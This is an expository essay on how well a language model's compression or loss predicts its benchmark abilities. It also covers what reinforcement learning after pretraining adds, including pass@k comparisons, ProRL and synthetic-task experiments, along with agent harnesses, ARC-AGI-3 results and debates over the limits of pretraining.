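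Size can't explain the results for coding and mathematics. Mistral-7B and the 65-billion-weight version of Llama 1, both from 2023, compress the mathematics papers to 0.443 and 0.441 bits per character and score 35.0 and 34.9, although the Llama model is about nine times as large. Compression is a far better guide to their scores than size. In coding, the smallest Code Llama, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights, compresses code better and scores higher than the general-purpose Llama 2 with 70 billion.

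Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code. The extra training improved both its predictions of code and its ability to write it. Better prediction may have produced better programming, or practice with code may have improved two partly separate skills. Comparing finished models can't distinguish these explanations, because developers can't improve compression without changing the model or its training. Researchers can, however, vary one part of the training at a time and check whether models with the same loss still get the same scores.

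### Newer code models and a curved relationship

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models, such as Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder, both released in 2024. They found no clear correlation between compression and scores on the three Python benchmarks that Huang and colleagues had used.

They suspected the tests were at fault. All three benchmarks consist of writing short pieces of Python, which is a small part of programming. Base models also often give answers that a grading program can't read, or write a placeholder such as "TODO" where the code should be. Other models had seen questions and answers during pretraining, which inflated their scores.

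Xuyang and colleagues therefore put together a broader set of benchmarks, which covers several programming languages and tests whether models can write code, repair it, explain it and work out what it does. They also briefly trained every model further on 4,995 examples in the format of the benchmarks, to teach the format without teaching any programming. The examples came from sources that the models had probably already seen, and training stopped once no more than about 1% of a model's answers were empty. On one benchmark, the number of empty answers from StarCoder2-3B, a 2024 model, fell from 136 to 1.

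The researchers measured compression on 17 million characters of code, 41% of it Python, from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. After these changes, the correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score was −0.956, and it was the same on a second, private collection of code. If the logarithm falls in a straight line as bits per character rise, the score itself follows a curve, and each equal saving in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor.

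Suppose each reduction of 0.1 bits per character doubles the score, so that models at 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 bits score 10, 20, 40 and 80. Someone who tests only models between 0.30 and 0.25 bits will see scores from 40 to 56.6. Halfway along that range, the curve gives 47.6 and a straight line between the endpoints gives 48.3. No benchmark is precise enough to show that difference, because rewording the questions can change a score by two points or more. Over the whole range from 0.50 to 0.20 bits, the curve gives 28 at the midpoint and the straight line gives 45.

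A high correlation doesn't show that a relationship is linear, either. Seven evenly spaced models on this curve, from 0.50 to 0.20 bits, have a correlation of −0.96 between bits and score, even though the curve is more than five times as steep at one end as at the other.

Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study saw a straight line because its models covered only a nearly straight part of the curve. The earlier study's coding results cover quite a wide range, with average scores from 8.5 to 52. But they don't settle whether the relationship is straight or curved, because the correlation is about −0.94 whether one uses the scores or their logarithms. Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm because it fitted their own results with an error of 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line. These errors may not be comparable, since one is in units of the score and the other in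 units of its logarithm, and the paper doesn't mention converting them. The curve also can't continue indefinitely, since in the example another saving of 0.1 bits would take the score from 80 to 160 out of 100.

The relationship was also weaker for individual tasks than for the average. It was poor for SQL, a database query language that the models had probably seen much less of than Python. One multilingual benchmark showed no logarithmic relationship, partly because several Qwen models followed their answers with long stretches of meaningless text. These models could predict code well but still fail to stop writing at the right point.

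Neither study includes a model from 2025 or later, so neither shows whether the relationship holds for the much more capable models of 2026.

### Models with the same loss

A more direct test is to train models of different sizes on the same data and compare them when they reach the same loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, did this with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights. They trained each on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested it about every 43 billion tokens.

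On all 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size and however long they had trained. The same pattern held in 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

This is better evidence than a correlation between finished models from different companies. If size affected the scores in some way that the loss didn't reflect, the larger models would have done better at the same loss. When the data, the division into tokens and the network design are the same, the loss seems to capture nearly everything about size and training time that matters for these tests. Published results for Meta's first Llama models, from 2023, show the same pattern, except that early in training the largest model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss.

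Better compression can go with worse performance even when the training data stay the same. When Uzunoglu and colleagues varied how much preceding text their models could use, benchmark scores fell beyond about 2,000 tokens, but the loss on separate test texts kept improving up to about 8,000. This may be partly because the benchmark questions are short, so being able to use a long context doesn't help with them.

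### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Du and colleagues found that scores on eight of the benchmarks improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then their scores began to rise. The threshold was about the same for all four, in both English and Chinese.

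Researchers often call abilities that appear in this way emergent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) originally defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Du and colleagues use loss instead of size, so an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss don't. This explains why a small model with enough training can have an ability that a larger model with less training lacks.

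In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a question counts only as right or wrong, a model can improve for a long time before its score changes. Du and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the models gave to the right answer, and this too stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold.

Another measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of the four options, so lower is better. A model that always gives each option 1/4 gets (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75. Before the threshold, the models did no better than this. Their early improvement may therefore only reflect less confidence in wrong answers, and isn't evidence that they had learned anything about the answers.

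Thresholds limit what a straight line can predict. Someone who had tested only models with losses above 2.2 would have seen no relationship between loss and exam scores. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing well-trained models, and they warn that their result may not apply to models in which the tested abilities haven't yet appeared. Du and colleagues add that further thresholds at lower losses are not guaranteed, and their value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokens.

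### Predicting one task at a time

Averages over several benchmarks hide differences between tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) separately re-examined each of the 46 tasks in a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as predictable if its results lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a curved relationship between loss and score could also count. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse as the loss fell, rose and then fell, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

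Some of these failures probably come from the design of the experiments. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, but a clear one in the study by Gadre and colleagues, whose models covered a wider range of losses. Results on a common-sense test were irregular in Gadre's study but regular in Magnusson's, where the models had more answer choices. Performance on a task may therefore depend on the loss even when no trend is visible, but a developer can't then use the loss to predict how the next model will do on that task.

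The choice of text caused further problems when the models had trained on different data. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on programming languages instead, the C4 models did better at a given loss, even though the test scores were the same as before.

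Suppose model 1 has a loss of 2.0 on web pages and 1.2 on code, while model 2 has 2.1 on web pages and 1.0 on code. If both score 60 on a test, model 2 seems to perform better for its loss on web pages, and model 1 seems to perform better for its loss on code. Both comparisons are valid, but neither shows which model learned more from its data in general.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, therefore assume a link between loss and ability only for models trained on the same data. They cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that such models have the same abilities at the same loss even if their network designs and tokens differ. If that result is right, it extends what Du and colleagues found, and differences in training data are the most likely reason that models with equal losses get different scores. The gap in scores can be large. In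 the study by Huang and colleagues, Qwen-14B compresses web pages slightly worse than the smallest Llama 2 but scores five points higher on knowledge and common sense.

### Equal loss before further training

Two models that give the same probabilities to every text will answer questions in the same way. But they may represent the text differently internally, which can matter when someone trains them further or uses their internal activity for another task.

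Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied this question with artificial languages simple enough that they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Most of their networks filled in hidden words, as BERT does, so the results may not fully apply to next-token prediction. After pretraining, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify grammatical categories from a network's internal activity.

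| What the classifier reads | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Network trained to be bad at other tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The exact probabilities of the hidden word | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row represents a perfect predictor that contains nothing except its predictions. It has the lowest possible loss but is the least useful for both tasks. In other experiments, larger networks scored 2 to 7 percentage points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Networks also kept improving at other tasks after their loss had stopped falling.

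Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language of brackets. Every sentence has as many opening as closing brackets, and the network has to fill in one that is hidden. It can do this perfectly by counting the brackets, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both methods have the lowest possible loss, but only counting helps if the next task is to find how many brackets are unmatched in an arbitrary string. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network, counting is the "flattest" solution, meaning the one where small changes to the weights affect the loss least. They also prove that ordinary training tends to move towards flatter solutions once the loss is at its minimum.

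Du and colleagues object that this theory applies only to networks close to the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are not close to it. They also point out that they tested their own models by prompting, without further training. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. At the losses language models reach, the loss may be a good guide to what a base model can do when prompted, but a worse guide to what it can do after further training.

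Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found an example in a real language model, OLMo-1B (2024), which newer models have since replaced. After the same kind of training on instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They explain that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any later change, so training on instructions damages more of what the model has learned.

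Liu and colleagues saw the opposite, as their networks became flatter and more useful with extra pretraining. The experiments differed in their networks, their data and how close they came to the lowest possible loss, and they don't show which of these differences matters. But both results imply that a developer who chooses a base model only by its loss may not end up with the best model after post-training.

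## What training after next-token prediction adds

Post-training for the leading AI systems of 2026 includes worked solutions, tasks with checkable answers, and jobs that involve using tools and running code. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes how developers combine them. The finished systems can also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Their scores therefore don't measure what next-token prediction achieved by itself.

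### Rewards instead of log loss

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model answers a question x in its own words. A program then gives the answer y a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training maximises

average of r(x, y), over questions x and the model's own answers y.

Log loss depends on the probabilities a model gives to text that someone else wrote, while the reward depends only on whether the model's own answers are right. Suppose people asked to halve 1 write "1/2" 60% of the time, "0.5" 30% of the time, and the wrong answer, "2", 10% of the time.

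| Model | "1/2" | "0.5" | "2" | Average reward | Log loss on people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches what people write | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 | 1.30 bits |
| Removes most errors | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 0.999 | 1.81 bits |
| Settles on one answer | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.99 | 2.68 bits |

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence. In the standard case, the best model under this penalty has the starting model's probabilities, with every right answer's probability multiplied by the same factor and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Yang (2026) uses this formula in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. The second row shows the result for a factor of 100. Without the penalty, the reward doesn't favour keeping both right answers, so a model can end up like the one in the third row.

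Both changes earn more reward but make the model worse at predicting what people write. Worse prediction is unavoidable in the example because the first model already has the true frequencies, and no other probabilities can have a lower log loss. A real base model only approximates the frequencies of human text, but pretraining has already heavily optimized it to match them, so changing its weights for another purpose will usually raise its loss on ordinary text.

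OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early example of calibration getting worse after post-training. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, with an average gap of 0.007. After post-training, the gap was 0.074. Calibration isn't the same as log loss, but overconfidence increases log loss. If a model is 95% confident but right 70% of the time, its log loss is about 0.47 bits per question higher than if its confidence were 70%.

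Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured how well a model predicted other systems' reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. On competition problems that the model couldn't solve before or after training, its loss on solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 3.13 to 3.90 bits per token. On olympiad problems that it had newly learned to solve, its loss on such solutions fell from 0.72 to 0.46 bits per token. This is only indirect evidence about ordinary text, because an AI system wrote the solutions and the starting model had already had some post-training. But it suggests that the training improved prediction where it helped the model find answers and worsened it elsewhere.

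A right-or-wrong reward also provides little information, at most one bit for an entire answer, even if the answer is 10,000 tokens long. At the 2.7 bits per token calculated earlier, 10,000 tokens of new text contain about 27,000 bits, although much of that is unpredictable detail. This difference makes it plausible that reinforcement learning mainly selects among things a model can already do.

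### Many attempts at the same problem

The most common method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards. It raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all the answers are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

To find out whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the starting model many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt has a probability of

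1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

of solving the problem within k attempts. With 256 attempts, that is 92% if p is 1%, but only 2.5% if p is 0.01%.

Suppose a starting model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1%, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 51%.

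Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with sound reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the pattern.

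In this comparison, distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems a model could solve. Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's solutions by minimising log loss on their text, so it is a form of next-token training. But the stronger model was DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning.

Yang retested four of the models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The starting models overtook all four, but in three cases the lead could have been due to chance, and the fourth was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Yang calculates that detecting some of these small differences would take several thousand problems, so the effect may still exist.

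The limit on answer length also matters. In one comparison with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model ran out of space in 31% of its answers and the trained model in 12%. Yang therefore raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and tested two trained versions of each starting model on 1,060 new problems. The starting model with 1.5 billion weights overtook both of its trained versions, but the one with 7 billion weights showed no clear lead over either of its trained versions.

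### Prolonged reinforcement learning

ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, is the best-known evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual. They used a KL penalty to preserve variety and periodically reset the reference model used to calculate it. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model failed to solve even in many attempts.

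Wu and colleagues tested a later version of ProRL on about 3,400 questions, with more than 1,000 attempts at most of them. It solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may not solve it in a given test. But if the two models were equally good, gains and losses should be about equally common.

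Most of ProRL's improvement was in reliability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, it succeeded on 96% of first attempts, compared with 12% for the starting model, yet both models solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On Yang's 1,060 problems, ProRL was 11.4 percentage points ahead after one attempt and 2.1 points behind after 128.

Yang traces the loss to a small number of problems. The starting model solved each of two problems from a 2024 mathematics competition in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. In the models with a real loss, the loss came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, and usually did so even when given the first part of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long. Many other hard problems became several times easier. Reinforcement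 learning therefore doesn't narrow a model's abilities evenly, and a small loss of coverage can accompany a large gain in usefulness.

### Solutions the starting model never found

Experiments with artificial tasks give better evidence that reinforcement learning can create something new, because researchers control what the model has seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a Transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only for the final result. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time used too many tokens.

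The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that were not in the pretraining data, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which combines the two rules above.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a public language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time. Reinforcement learning then led it to combine steps. Within 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. Beforehand, it had rarely solved such circuits even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it also used one type of shortcut that the training had never required, correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

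This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures. But the length limit made the old procedure fail, since the model solved 39 of 40 circuits when one-step solutions fitted within it. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned much shorter solutions, but leaves open whether it could have solved the hard problems with more space.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in which a short program must sort coloured tapes. They adapted the puzzles from an old computer game and invented a programming language for them, so no model could have seen the solutions. In 128 attempts, another version of Qwen3-4B failed every puzzle in one family. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because no attempt earned a reward.

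The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. After about 100 training steps, they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for another 450 steps or so, then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Training with partial credit had led the model to produce occasional complete solutions, which GRPO could then reinforce. In separate tests, models trained this way handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks, but did poorly when a task needed a different kind of solution.

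### Old steps in new combinations

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as new. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It gets all ten right in about 6 of every million attempts, so it has only a 0.6% chance of finding a complete solution in 1,024 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem in 60% of attempts. By Yue and colleagues' test, this is a new ability, although the model could already carry out each step some of the time.

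In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes testing a model before reinforcement learning to measure how often it produces complete solutions and whether it can carry out the separate steps. If it can do both, reinforcement learning should mainly make success more reliable. If it can carry out the steps but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it a new combination, provided that some attempts succeed. If it can't carry out the steps, it probably needs other training first.

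In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some versions could perform every step but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. Reinforcement learning worked after a modest amount of training on examples that combined the steps. This explains much of the conflict between the earlier results. Yue and colleagues tested mostly familiar kinds of mathematics, where base models already produce complete solutions. Abdulsalam and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues, chose tasks where base models don't, then used easier problems or partial credit to provide rewards.

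The length and order of training also matter. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) concludes that early reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and that longer training can widen it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model improved its results with both 1 and 32 attempts per problem. When the researchers first trained the model on example solutions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

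Some of the measured improvement from reinforcement learning has little to do with reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a model with 1.5 billion weights and found that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened internal features related to layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around a final answer. When answers also had to be in the right format to count, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Strengthening the same features directly in the starting model, without reinforcement learning, raised it to 19.2%. With much longer training, accuracy regardless of format also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%, so reasoning improved too, but more slowly.

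The evidence suggests to me that, on ordinary mathematics, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing successes reliable, but in suitable conditions it can also combine known steps into procedures that the model would almost never have produced. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that this second effect depends on pretraining. Such shortcuts hardly developed when they pretrained models on the same rules but with fewer long chains of simplifying steps. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they don't show how much the far larger training runs of leading companies can add.

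### Current systems and the software around them

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into small interactive games without telling it the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score among leading models was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every company's model.

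On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. The model was the same, so the extra 37 percentage points came from the setup. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is hard to attribute to any one cause, because the systems behind those scores differ in pretraining, post-training and how long they can reason. The results show that systems which begin with text prediction can become good at unfamiliar games, but not how good a base model would be.

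### Measuring agents in bits

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, propose a way to separate these contributions. They measure how many bits an entire system, including its tools and documents, needs to reproduce a target such as a text or an answer. The value of a component is

average code length without it − average code length with it.

| Target | Component added | Bits without it | Bits with it |
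|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text written backwards | Tool that reverses each line | 2.88 per byte | 0.74 per byte |
| Moves in chess games | List of legal moves | 9.83 per move | 6.55 per move |
| Answers to factual questions | Relevant documents | 24.5 per answer | 6.2 per answer |
| Proteins of a required type | Feedback on failed attempts | 403 per sequence | 28 per sequence |

The chess program removes illegal moves from the model's predictions and scales up the probabilities of the legal ones. This saves 3.28 bits per move, as one would expect if the model had given legal moves only about a tenth of its probability.

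Code length can also show progress that a success rate would not. An answer that takes 24.5 bits has a probability of about 1 in 24 million, and one that takes 6.2 bits has a probability of about 1 in 74. In a test with one attempt per question, two systems that gave the correct answer with these probabilities would both nearly always fail, although the second is much closer to succeeding.

For the proteins, any sequence that passes certain checks is good enough. The sender tries up to 32 random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices, and transmits one that works, which takes about 6 bits. If none works, the sender has to encode the original protein exactly. Feedback raised the success rate from 68% to 98%. Each failure avoided saves roughly 1,250 bits, and this accounts for nearly all of the saving, so code length adds little to what the success rate already shows.

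The method has the same weakness as a raw compression rate, because it doesn't count the information stored in the tools and documents. If a document contains the answer, the answer takes few bits to encode, however little the model understands. The method also needs a known target, but an agent often has to act when nobody knows the best action. AIXI likewise treats prediction and planning as separate. Qin and Zhang describe their experiments as small and exploratory, and they haven't tested whether systems with shorter codes do better at real work.

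### What to expect from more pretraining

*The Scaling Hypothesis* represents the view that pretraining is the source of a model's generality and that more of it will bring further abilities. The experiments on reinforcement learning give this view some support, since that training works best when the model already has the necessary steps. A distinctive prediction of this view is that if two base models get the same post-training, the one with the lower loss on varied text should also do better on tasks that nobody trained it for, including tasks without checkable answers. The previous section's example of a model that got worse at learning instructions after extra pretraining suggests that this won't always happen.

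Others expect pretraining to run into limits. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. In a talk that December, Sutskever said pretraining as we know it would end because there is only one internet.

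The loss formula used earlier, 1.69 + 410.7 t^(−0.28) nats, shows how small the remaining gains in average loss may be.

| Tokens of text | Predicted loss | Amount above the floor of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.87 nats | 0.18 nats |
| 10 trillion | 1.78 nats | 0.09 nats |
| 100 trillion | 1.74 nats | 0.05 nats |
| 300 trillion | 1.73 nats | 0.04 nats |

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of text would remove, and its value is as rough an estimate as the rest of the formula. As the example of adding numbers showed, a valuable skill may change the average loss by only a few millionths of a bit. The table therefore doesn't settle whether the last few hundredths of a nat matter. Those who emphasise the limits predict that even large increases in pretraining on human text will bring shrinking gains, and that progress will depend more on reinforcement learning, generated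 data and longer reasoning.

Zenil and colleagues point out that training a model only to reproduce its own output does not push it to improve, because a perfect copy would already have the lowest possible loss. They argue that a system that generates its own training text will stop improving, however much computing power it has, without a check from outside the model, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a test of whether a program works. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers provides such checks in mathematics and programming, but many other subjects have nothing as reliable.

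Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the approach more completely. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His alternative, called JEPA, also learns by prediction, but it predicts an abstract description of what comes next, for instance in a video, and can ignore details that nobody could predict. Log loss penalizes a model for every such detail.

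LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. His view implies that systems built on text prediction will keep falling short of this kind of learning, even with more text and reinforcement learning, and that systems trained on the physical world in another way will overtake them. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against the broader claim that systems built on text prediction can't cope with unfamiliar environments. They are weaker evidence about driving, because the benchmark's games are small, simulated worlds in which mistakes do little harm.
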